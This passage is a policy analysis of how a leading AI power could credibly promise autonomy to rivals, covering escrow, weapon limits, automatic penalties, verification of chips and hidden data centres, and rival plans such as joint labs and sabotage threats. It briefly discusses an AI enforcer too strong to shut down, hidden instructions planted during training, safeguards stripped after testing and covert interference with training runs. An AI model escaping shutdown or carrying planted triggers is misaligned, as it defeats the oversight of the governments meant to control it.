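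Patell and Guest propose starting the clock later, when American AI passes an agreed threshold, and returning the deposit some years afterwards. That would give rivals a period of relative safety when they most need it, which they could use to catch up or to negotiate a more lasting order. But somebody has to decide when the threshold has been crossed, and the leading state would have a reason to push for an early date, since it would get its assets back sooner. Washington might choose a test that showed its systems were already dominant, and so start the clock while it was still years from being able to attack.

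A better solution is to put in escrow an asset that its owner can still use, so that it can stay there forever. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and train and run its models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips have weaknesses of their own as a deposit. They lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. It could also prepare to break its promise by copying its best models to data centres at home. Anyone with physical access to the chips might try to steal the models running on them, so few countries would be both trustworthy enough to guard American secrets and independent enough to defy Washington.

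Finally, a dominant state might take the deposit back. A country strong enough to disarm China could probably also seize a warehouse or data centre in a smaller country. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the attack, so the leading state would have to strike the rival and the deposit at the same moment. If it had a 90% chance of success against each, independently, it would succeed at both 81% of the time. That is a modest improvement for the rival, and it disappears if nobody notices the attack. Spreading the deposit across five countries would help more, because at 90% each, the chance of recovering all of it would fall to about 59%.

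### Weapons that can fire only in defence

The engineer Eric Drexler described active shields, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He observed that defence had always required weapons that were also useful for attack, and hoped that better technology could separate the two. A weapon that could sense its surroundings and fire only after an enemy had attacked could not be used in a first strike.

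American nuclear warheads already carry electronic locks, known as permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised people from using them. These locks enforce the government's control over its weapons, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

To be reassured, a rival would have to know that a weapon was an active shield, that nobody had removed its limits, and that the United States was not building replacements without them. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since the United States already has thousands of nuclear warheads and many more conventional missiles without such limits. Adding a few defensive weapons to that force could even make a rival less safe, because interceptors that cannot attack anyone would still protect the United States from retaliation after its other weapons had struck first.

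The weapon's software must also judge from sensor data whether an attack has begun, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. The leading state might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. In the negotiations, each would also argue for whichever trigger it secretly knew how to trick. AI systems remain easy to deceive with inputs designed for the purpose, so both sides would find it hard to trust a trigger that relied on them.

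Simpler limits are more promising. A geofence disables a weapon when it enters a forbidden area, so the software only has to determine the weapon's location. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American intercontinental missile, that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, and no president would accept that for the nuclear arsenal. Geofences make more sense for new weapons that the United States does not yet rely on for deterrence, such as swarms of AI-designed drones, though they do nothing about cyberattacks.

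An active shield does not have to be perfect to be useful. A rival would have less to fear from American weapons that worked well in defence and badly in a surprise attack, even if a determined president could override some of the limits.

### Automatic penalties

An automatic degradation mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or parts of the financial system, whenever credible evidence showed that the United States had launched a first strike. Patell and Guest's simple example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. The mechanism resembles escrow, except that there is no holder for the United States to threaten, bribe or invade.

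The closest precedent for automatic penalties is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the following month. The procedure worked as written, because Russia and China could not veto a penalty that needed no vote. But they rejected the result as invalid, and the effect of the sanctions still depended on governments choosing to apply them, which would not be true of a switch in a data centre.

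A dominant state would want a way to stop the switch in case of error, because a false alarm could cripple its defences, but it could also use that override to escape the penalty. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be about 18%. A rival could also forge evidence of an American first strike, which would disarm the United States more cheaply than any missile. Patell and Guest think that forging authenticated messages may be harder than jamming real ones, but that making radar or seismic sensors report a false event may be easier than completely hiding a real one.

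Locking the assets for a limited period would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also weaken the penalty. A first strike is meant to be over quickly, so if the lock took effect only after the rival had lost its weapons, a 90-day pause would merely delay the occupation. To deter an aggressive president, the lock would have to last long enough for the rival to recover, or cover whatever he needed to control the rival's country afterwards.

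The leading state could also train new AI systems outside the mechanism. The expense of building a second set of data centres and models would be some deterrent, and the trigger could extend to any such attempt. But the mechanism would then have to detect secret projects, and a foreclosure guarantee faces the same problem of proof. The switch would also be on American soil, where American engineers could quietly disconnect it.

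## Mechanisms the rivals would run together

China could not stop American engineers from disconnecting a switch on American soil, but it might trust a mechanism that its own people had helped design and still monitored. Such mechanisms need both governments to take part, so the two must set them up while each can still offer the other something or threaten it.

### Balanced growth

One approach replaces a single enormous promise with a long series of small ones. The two governments agree on a ratio between their strengths and then expand in proportion. If one grows too fast or grabs something outside its share, the other imposes a penalty of about the same size, and they return to the agreed path. According to Forethought, cooperation can hold on three conditions:

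- each side can observe the other's resources and military capabilities;
- no single breach can be decisive;
- both sides are patient enough to value future cooperation above a quick gain.

Suppose a breach brings an immediate gain of 5 and the penalties cost 1 in every later year. A government that values each year at 90% of the one before counts the penalties as 9 in total and keeps its word. A government that values each year at only 80% counts them as 4 and cheats. Observation matters too, because the penalties start only when the other side notices the breach. If noticing took an extra six years, even the patient government would count the penalties as about 4.8 and cheat.

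The advantage from an undetected breach also compounds. If two equal economies agree to grow at 30% a year and one secretly grows at 50%, it is only 15% larger than the other after one year but twice as large after five.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the best precedent for ensuring that no single breach is decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand long-range missiles, and the treaty limited each country to defending two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Both countries remained vulnerable to devastating retaliation, so neither could make a first strike safe through a small violation.

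In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived those six years partly because one radar could not shield a country. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and American leaders no longer saw much value in staying vulnerable to missiles.

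Rivals could apply the same idea to AI by leaving their main data centres exposed to each other's attacks. Forethought reasons that a state would then need a much larger lead before it gained from breaking the deal. But it thinks the balance could be too fragile, because a state might amass the decisive technologies in secret. A radar takes years to build in the open, whereas a better training method can spread across existing data centres without any change visible from above. The hardest of the three conditions to meet is therefore that no single breach can be decisive.

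Balanced growth also requires the largest sacrifice from the leading state. To hold the ratio steady, the United States would have to slow down or supply China with chips and income.

### Renegotiation in stages

An initial deal of about twenty years, as Forethought suggests, would follow the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Twelve governments signed it, including seven that claimed territory there. They set the claims aside without settling them, banned military activity, and let one another inspect any station at any time. From 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any of them could call a conference to review it.

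The Antarctic Treaty could be reviewed from 1991 but did not expire then, which probably mattered a great deal. No government called a conference that year, so the old terms continued. By then the governments had learned more about what they wanted. In 1988 they negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. The treaty was easy to keep, however, because nobody could yet make money from Antarctic minerals. A settlement about AI would come up for review just as the thing it divided was becoming enormously valuable.

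A deal that lapses on a fixed date is more dangerous, because the penalties for cheating lapse with it. In the earlier example, a government that cheats gains 5 and loses 1 a year. Even a perfectly patient government would gain from cheating once fewer than five years remained. Its rival can work this out too and has a reason to cheat a little earlier, which gives the first government a reason to cheat earlier still. Both may therefore be racing long before the deal ends.

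The parties could keep the deal from nearing its end by extending it by one year every year, so that twenty years always remained. A refusal to extend would give the other side twenty years' warning. But if AI made a century of progress possible in less than a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, those twenty years could bring two centuries of change. Reviews tied to AI capabilities would avoid this problem, but the parties would then argue over the threshold, as they would over when to return a deposit.

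### Retaliation entrusted to AI

Once a first strike has landed, hitting back saves nobody, so an attacker may gamble that the victim's leaders will hold their fire. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partial answer, a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. By most accounts, if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The system's only response was retaliation on the largest possible scale. Moscow also kept it secret, so it could hardly deter anyone.

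Forethought proposes that each side give AI systems authority over retaliation. These systems would respond even when a human leader no longer saw any point in it, and could match the response to the breach. If inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips, for example, the system might suspend a set amount of trade until the owner declared them. Leaders who were frightened, bribed or distracted could not quietly drop the matter.

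Two such systems could provoke each other if each treated the other's penalty as a new breach. If each answered with 90% of the damage it received, a false alarm that did 1 unit of damage would lead to 10 units in total. At 50% the total would be 2, and at 110% the damage would keep growing. Milder responses are safer, but a government that expects a penalty of only half its gain would still profit from cheating. It would be better to agree that a penalty carried out under published rules never counts as a breach, although each system would then have to tell a penalty from an attack.

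Inspection is the greater difficulty. Engineers could have checked the Dead Hand by tracing its sensors and wiring, but to check an AI system they would have to predict its behaviour in a war that has never happened. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that the systems are uninterpretable, and that they analyse information differently from people. He is writing about conflict between AI and humanity, but a Chinese inspector would have the same trouble with an American system. Thorough testing would also show the inspector what evidence the system reacts to, and therefore what to hide from it. A simple device with fixed rules would be easier to inspect but would lack the precision that makes AI attractive for the job.

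### A jointly built enforcer

The United States and China could also jointly build an impartial third military, run by AI systems bound to enforce the treaty. According to Forethought, nobody has managed this with human soldiers because an enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks AI could change this, since both governments would design the system's motives, which could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

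Today's AI systems are neither, and someone could capture the enforcer without openly attacking it. An engineer could plant a hidden instruction during training, the country hosting its computers could seize them, or its chip supplier could build in a flaw. The two governments could also capture it together and turn it on everyone else, so other countries have good reason to want a say in its design. Goldstein expects commitment problems between humanity and advanced AI, too. If he is right, an enforcer stronger than either government would be another powerful party whose promises they could not rely on.

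The enforcer's strength would also matter. If the two governments each had a strength of 10, an enforcer with a strength of 15 could defeat either one but not both together, so they could still shut it down if it went wrong. An enforcer with a strength of 25 could defeat both together, so they could not shut it down.

The rules might also prove wrong. Suppose the treaty forbids interference with another country's computer networks, and the enforcer applies this to a security update that an American company sends to its customers in China. Someone would need the power to correct the enforcer, and they could also use that power to corrupt it.

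| Who can change the enforcer's rules | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Either government alone | Whichever acts first captures it |
| Both governments together | The one that benefits from a mistake blocks the repair |
| A panel of other countries | A dominant state bribes or threatens the members |
| Nobody | A drafting mistake becomes permanent |

Requiring both governments to agree is probably the least bad choice, because if one blocks a repair, the original bargain stays in place. The enforcer could also suspend any penalty that both governments opposed, which would deal with the security update without rewriting the treaty.

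A gentler version is to merge functions that both countries already perform, so that each comes to depend on the other. European governments began this way in 1951, when six of them put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make another war between them unthinkable. European governments later shared trade policy and, in many cases, a currency. The United States and China might start with a joint centre for warning of missile launches or AI accidents, which is a separate plan from building the AI system together. But dependence restrains a state only while it needs what the other provides. Hong Kong, for example, became less valuable to the mainland as its share of China's economy shrank.

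### Whether AI could end the commitment problem

Some writers on AI expect much more from such an enforcer. They think it could free states from the "Thucydides trap", the tendency of a rising power and an established one to drift into war. The term is named after the Greek historian who blamed Sparta's war with Athens on Spartan fear of Athenian growth.

The argument starts from the commitment problem. Rival states would all be richer if they disarmed together, but none will disarm first on a promise alone. Citizens can rely on contracts because their government punishes people who break them. States have occasionally set up an enforcer like this over themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of their defence. Rivals have never trusted a worldwide body with that much force, partly because no human institution can guarantee that it will keep the same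 rules. An AI system in charge of weapons might follow the same rules indefinitely.

Advanced AI systems could also negotiate and verify the deal in ways that diplomats cannot, such as examining each other's weights, holding the weights in joint custody, or training a successor together. Even governments with incompatible goals should prefer a lottery, weighted by their strength, to a war that harms both. Leaders would not need complete trust, because AI would already be running much of their armies and economies, and the deal would only have to look better than a preventive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. Small agreements would lead to broader ones until no state kept independent forces. If no agreement came, one state might outgrow the rest. In both cases one actor would end up holding all the hard power, and unlike past empires, an AI system would have no rivals and would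 not age.

The most serious objection is that the progress that would make an enforcer possible would also shift power faster, and a frightened government might attack before the enforcer was built. Nobody has shown that AI will improve coordination before it gives one side the chance to take control. Checking is also a problem, because the AI system that inspects the deal needs inspecting itself, and one side might have sabotaged a jointly trained successor. Supporters reasonably reply that the evidence only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. But rivals may not agree that the deal is better if they judge their chances differently or count each other's losses as gains.

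Even a successful deal could be a bad one, because it would lock in the balance of power that existed when it was signed. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to countries, a few rulers could divide the world among themselves and dispossess everyone else. A trailing state might keep its courts, schools and ruling party, but the enforcer would decide what autonomy meant, and the state would have no army to defend its own reading of the treaty.

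### What both sides would have to check

Every arrangement described so far depends on each side knowing what the other has. Most research on verification concerns treaties that would limit AI development, under which inspectors would look for forbidden amounts of computing. An autonomy settlement lets the leading state keep a very powerful system, so its rival has to check that the known systems follow the agreed terms, that no secret ones exist, and that nobody changes a system after its inspection.

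**Known systems.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large data centres. Chips could log their own activity, devices on the network could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Evidence could also come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. In a typical check, the owner would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trusted. Power readings would then show whether the declared work accounted for all the power used.

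Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 3.6 million are enough to keep 5,000 chips busy all month. That might be too few to train a leading model, but it could be plenty to run a cyberattack with an existing one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours limiting the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that they can answer users but cannot train a large model together. Under this limit, an already trained AI system could still plan the overthrow of a government.

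Checking how a system behaves requires testing the model itself. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule may fail to achieve its purpose even when compliance is perfectly verified. Inspectors could prove that a model had refused 10,000 test requests to attack China and still not know how it would respond to a request nobody had thought to test.

**Changes after testing.** Someone could strip a model's safeguards after the tests. Secure areas built into chips could guard against this by showing that the weights in use match the tested weights, without revealing them. *Mechanisms to Verify* (Scher and Thiergart) doubts that present chips would withstand a determined government.

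Research that improves a system is harder still to track. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. If researchers are AI programs that anyone can copy, they will be even harder to find than human ones. One of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists, testing models for gains in ability that their declared training cannot explain, might detect secret research without anyone finding the laboratory.

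**Hidden data centres.** The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that verification should start with hardware because advanced AI needs it and large installations are detectable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) focuses on how large they have to be. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks odd on buildings of that size. A hundred chips, by contrast, fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one test the study relies on, a program for classifying satellite images found every site above that 10-megawatt threshold and missed all four below it.

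These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 16,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and they expect that fuller tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

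Data centers hidden in unusual places may be less of a worry. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but that repairs would not. Meta's much smaller cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Satellites could also watch the shipyards and cable-laying ships during construction. Teague and colleagues think a government would more probably build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

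New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Their study covers technical feasibility but not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what either would do after finding a breach.

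International inspectors already have strong powers in other fields. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. No government has ever used this right, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. Whistleblowers might help more. Scher suggests offering rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, along with asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowers would probably be more forthcoming in an open society, so China might learn more from American whistleblowers than the United States would from Chinese ones.

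These mechanisms put at risk the secrets that keep the leading state ahead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as proving that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks new tools could verify compliance without requiring states or companies to expose what they most want to protect.

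Those tools are not ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that one kind of secure device attached to existing chips could be ready in under two years. Most other methods needed years of research. They thought making current AI systems refuse to violate treaties would probably take a few years, and might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could cheat the chip-based checks until research advances substantially, but whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation. A settlement signed next year would therefore rest mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

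### After one side has pulled ahead

Balanced growth would have ended by then, since its purpose is to stop either side from pulling ahead. A scheduled renegotiation would hurt the trailing state by making it bargain again from its weakest position, unless the treaty kept the old terms in force when talks failed.

The threat of AI-run retaliation would deter the leading state only while the weapons behind it could reach their targets. If the leading state could find China's submarines and intercept its missiles, an AI set to fire them would no longer deter it. A penalty that the leading state's own systems imposed on it would not depend on Chinese weapons, but Chinese inspectors would need continued access to the site where those systems run, and the leading state could expel them.

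Verification would fail in the same way, but expelling inspectors is itself a warning. How much that warning helps depends on what the trailing state can still do. A warning two years before dominance would leave time to disperse weapons, find allies or threaten war, whereas one two weeks before might only make a desperate attack more likely. The parties should therefore give inspectors the most access while the gap is still small, even though that is when each side has the least reason to think it needs them.

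Only the joint enforcer could restrain a dominant state without help from the trailing one, and only if it kept up with the dominant state's growth. Suppose the enforcer starts with a strength of 15 against the leading state's 10, and grows at 30% a year while the leading state grows at 50%. The leading state would overtake it in less than three years. To prevent this, both governments would have to give the enforcer a fixed share of every new generation of chips and models. If the leading state stopped delivering its share, the enforcer would have to decide, while it was still stronger, whether to use force against a government whose only violation so far was a missed shipment.

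## How the settlement compares with other plans

If a promise of autonomy needs an enforcer that grows as fast as the state it restrains, governments may prefer a plan that does not depend on a promise. Researchers and company leaders have proposed several. Some would share money or access to AI, and some would put a group of democracies ahead. Others would have the rivals build one system together, threaten to sabotage whoever pulls ahead, or prevent anyone from building a dominant system. For each plan, a trailing government would want to know what it would receive, who would control the AI, when it would have to agree, what it could do if the leader defected, and whether anyone with power supports the idea.

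### Income or access without a promise of autonomy

The simplest plans leave the leader in control of its AI and pay everyone else. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract committing an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In their example schedule, a company owes nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that, would give away about $250 billion a year.

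Companies can sign such a contract without a treaty, and signing now costs them almost nothing. But legislators in a company's home country could cancel the obligation, and companies can also change their own commitments. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but it removed the caps when it restructured in 2025.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes giving foreigners ownership instead of donations. Private companies would develop AGI under their government's regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. This is probably the easiest plan to start, because stock markets and property law already exist. A Chinese fund that owned a tenth of the leading company would collect a tenth of its dividends, which would give Beijing a reason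 not to attack the company's data centres. But the host government could still block or freeze foreign investments. The United States already reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies and would be unlikely to let Beijing buy a large voting stake. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days.

A third arrangement would follow the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and are entitled to the benefits of civilian nuclear technology. In an AI version, trailing states would give up building the most powerful systems and accept inspections, and the leading state would let them use its models for medicine, science and business. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis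 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NPT has 191 parties and that most observers think it has kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

Suppliers can withdraw access, however. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and a law that Congress passed in 1978 ended the shipments. India turned to France for fuel. If only one state had a dominant AI system, a country it cut off would have no other supplier, and the cutoff could happen within hours. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest leading models, citing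 undefined security concerns.

China's own proposals concentrate on poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China also proposes training, shared infrastructure and open models, alongside the language on sovereignty in its 2023 initiative. Many governments want this help now, and some of it would be hard to take back. A country that downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, can keep running it even if China later objects. But Chinese companies would decide which models to release, and during an intelligence explosion a year-old model would give a country little protection against a state using the latest one.

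Income alone would leave a rival dependent on the leading state, even if the payments were generous. Suppose the rival's economy produces 100 and grows 3% a year, while transfers from the leading state start at 5 and grow 30% a year. After ten years the transfers come to about 69 and the rival's own production to about 134, so a third of its income depends on the leader's discretion. The leader could then dictate the rival's laws by threatening to miss a payment, without invading. Congress put similar pressure on the Lakota when it threatened to withhold their food.

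All four arrangements combine easily with an autonomy settlement, which would forbid that kind of threat, but none can replace it. A trailing state negotiating for benefits should prefer ones it can keep, such as power stations, drug factories and model weights that it runs on its own computers.

### A democratic coalition that leads

Forethought wants several democracies to own the first AGI project jointly, because it thinks the project might turn into a world government. If one government ran the project and then became authoritarian, nobody could resist it, but partner governments in a joint project might be able to. Forethought would leave out autocracies, partly because Washington would probably refuse to share power with every country and might go ahead alone.

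It also argues that the exclusion loses little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. The first argument considers only the number of people represented and ignores how much the people left out disagree with the people inside, which is what worries an excluded government.

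Members' votes would be weighted so that small countries did not have far more power per person than large ones. The weights would stay fixed as populations changed, because a country might otherwise seize control by creating millions of digital citizens.

This plan already contains an autonomy settlement, because it would give rival governments large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought does not explain what would make the assurances credible, but the coalition itself might help. Suppose that each of five members has the 26% chance of turning aggressive over ten years used in an earlier example, and that three must agree before the project can attack anyone. If the chances were independent, the project would turn aggressive only about 11% of the time. They would not be fully independent, since a crisis that alarmed one member would probably alarm the others.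 If the United States held most of the votes, the coalition would not reassure outsiders. Outsiders would also lose leverage if the coalition contained the whole chip supply chain, because it would not need their components. Forethought proposes the plan tentatively, as something that becomes more desirable if a world government is a real possibility.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) urges America and its allies to win the race to superintelligence, but it also proposes a settlement. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other rivals and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. In return, the rivals would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. Aschenbrenner reasons that they would have no better option by then, and that the offer might prevent a desperate last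 attack.

The terms of his offer would give a rival nearly everything it could want from an autonomy settlement. But China would have no assurance during the years when it could still do serious damage, and no way to enforce the assurance once it came. Washington would still have some reason to make the offer, since in Moorhouse's model such a promise is worth making until victory is almost certain. Washington could remove much of the danger by announcing the same terms now.

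Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The entente would secure the chip supply chain, slow its adversaries' access to it, and gain military superiority. It would offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei also hoped that democracies could deliver information and AI services that autocracies could not block. The free Chinese tutor in the earlier example, beamed in by satellite, would be one such service. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's phrase for the result, an "eternal 1991", gives Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear for their security.

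Amodei's essays of January and June 2026 keep the coalition and spell out its terms. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that members share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join by meeting the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The coalition would "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed committed to repression. Under this plan, a rival government would be promised sovereignty only if it changed how it governs and joined the coalition.

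In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This conflicts directly with an autonomy settlement, since the sample clause forbids such covert action. He also raises, without quite adopting, the stronger position that autocracy may be a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists.

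This stems from the earlier worry that AI policing could make autocracies permanent. Amodei thinks this could happen even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, so a balance of power would not resolve his concern. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a democracy from an enemy that used only surveillance and propaganda, and Beijing should have the same doubt about its own weapons.

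This plan has more powerful supporters than the others. The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). American export controls already carry out part of Amodei's programme. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies should not squander their lead in computing power.

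The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks that nobody knows how to control AGI or is on course to find out in time, so the first country to build it would lose along with everyone else. He would have the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Companies could still build specialised tools. If he is right about control, his argument also rules out any autonomy settlement that allows somebody to win. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that obtaining an obedient AGI first is not enough, because the winner would also have to stop everyone else from building one, and it is unclear how.

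Critics who worry less about loss of control still have reason to object. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. Rendall and colleagues stress that at most one side can win the race, and that it may not be the United States.

A coalition could meet part of this criticism by promising not to overthrow outsiders, whatever it thought of them, while still keeping its best technology for members. This would require changing the trade rule suggested earlier, which lets each state refuse to sell its own goods but not stop others from selling theirs. If every maker of advanced chips belonged to the coalition, its members could cut off a rival completely while each claimed to be refusing only its own goods. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety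 First* suggests a milder approach, in which the United States keeps competing hard but tries to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the government's authority.

### One system built together

A trailing state would need less reassurance if neither side ever fell behind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that AI makes this possible in a way that missiles did not, because software costs almost nothing to copy. A leader that shared its best model would bring its rival level at once. They also think that no government would agree to give up advanced AI, since that would mean giving up cures and economic growth, whereas countries that agree to build fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and hospitals.

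The two governments cannot rely on a promise to share models, because either might secretly build a better model than the one it shares. Goldstein and Salib would therefore merge a leading laboratory from each country into the best one in the world. They imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek becoming "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay and the most computing power, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power used to run models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

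China would receive more from this plan than from an autonomy settlement, because it would have the same systems as the United States and would not have to trust American self-restraint. The plan would also remove much of the pressure to neglect safety. If one side left, the other would still have the latest joint model, so the side that left would gain only the improvements it could make by itself.

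That addition could still be decisive. A secret American project could start from everything OpenSeek had discovered, so it would need only enough chips to improve on those discoveries. At the tenfold research speed assumed earlier, three months of secret improvements would put the project two and a half years ahead. Goldstein and Salib's plan makes a secret project less rewarding, but it still relies on inspectors who can find one.

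The division of computing power may be a greater political obstacle than the laboratory. If American companies had five times as many chips as Chinese ones, an equal split would require them to hand over two-fifths of their chips. The present administration is tightening its chip controls and would be very unlikely to agree. The short post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* supports the idea, but few others outside academia visibly do.

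Goldstein and Salib's plan for a laboratory serving two superpowers combines well with an autonomy settlement. Everyone else would need a promise of autonomy from both superpowers, and the two would also need one from each other in case the laboratory broke up just as its models began to improve themselves.

The joint system that OscarD prefers, in his comment on the post by Forethought and finm, goes further, because a single superintelligence would decide on behalf of both countries. It would use a "moral parliament", in which each side's values carry an agreed weight. The two governments would agree on some core principles or on a method of moral reflection, train the system on Western and Chinese texts, and then let it act as it saw fit. He argues that one agent can balance two sets of values more easily than two armed rivals can bargain. The system would also solve enforcement, since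 other deals might need a jointly built enforcer anyway. He thinks the plan is not much less feasible than a treaty to share resources.

OscarD relies on each government being confident that reflection will prove it right. A less confident Chinese leader might fear that the system could one day conclude that the party should not rule. Even if it never did, China's share of the vote would not give it a veto. If the United States held 50% of the weight, China 40% and other countries 10%, the other countries could join the Americans in approving a change to how China governs itself. An autonomy clause could act as a constitutional right inside the system, protecting certain domestic matters from any vote. The more the clause covered, the less the system could act on what it learned from reflection. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replies that if the two governments were willing to cooperate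 this much, he would much rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely.

### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a plan that does not depend on trust or a signed agreement. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI. They expect a state that sees a rival racing towards sole possession of superintelligence to disable the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also argue against a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project,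 because an American attempt to control superintelligence exclusively could provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

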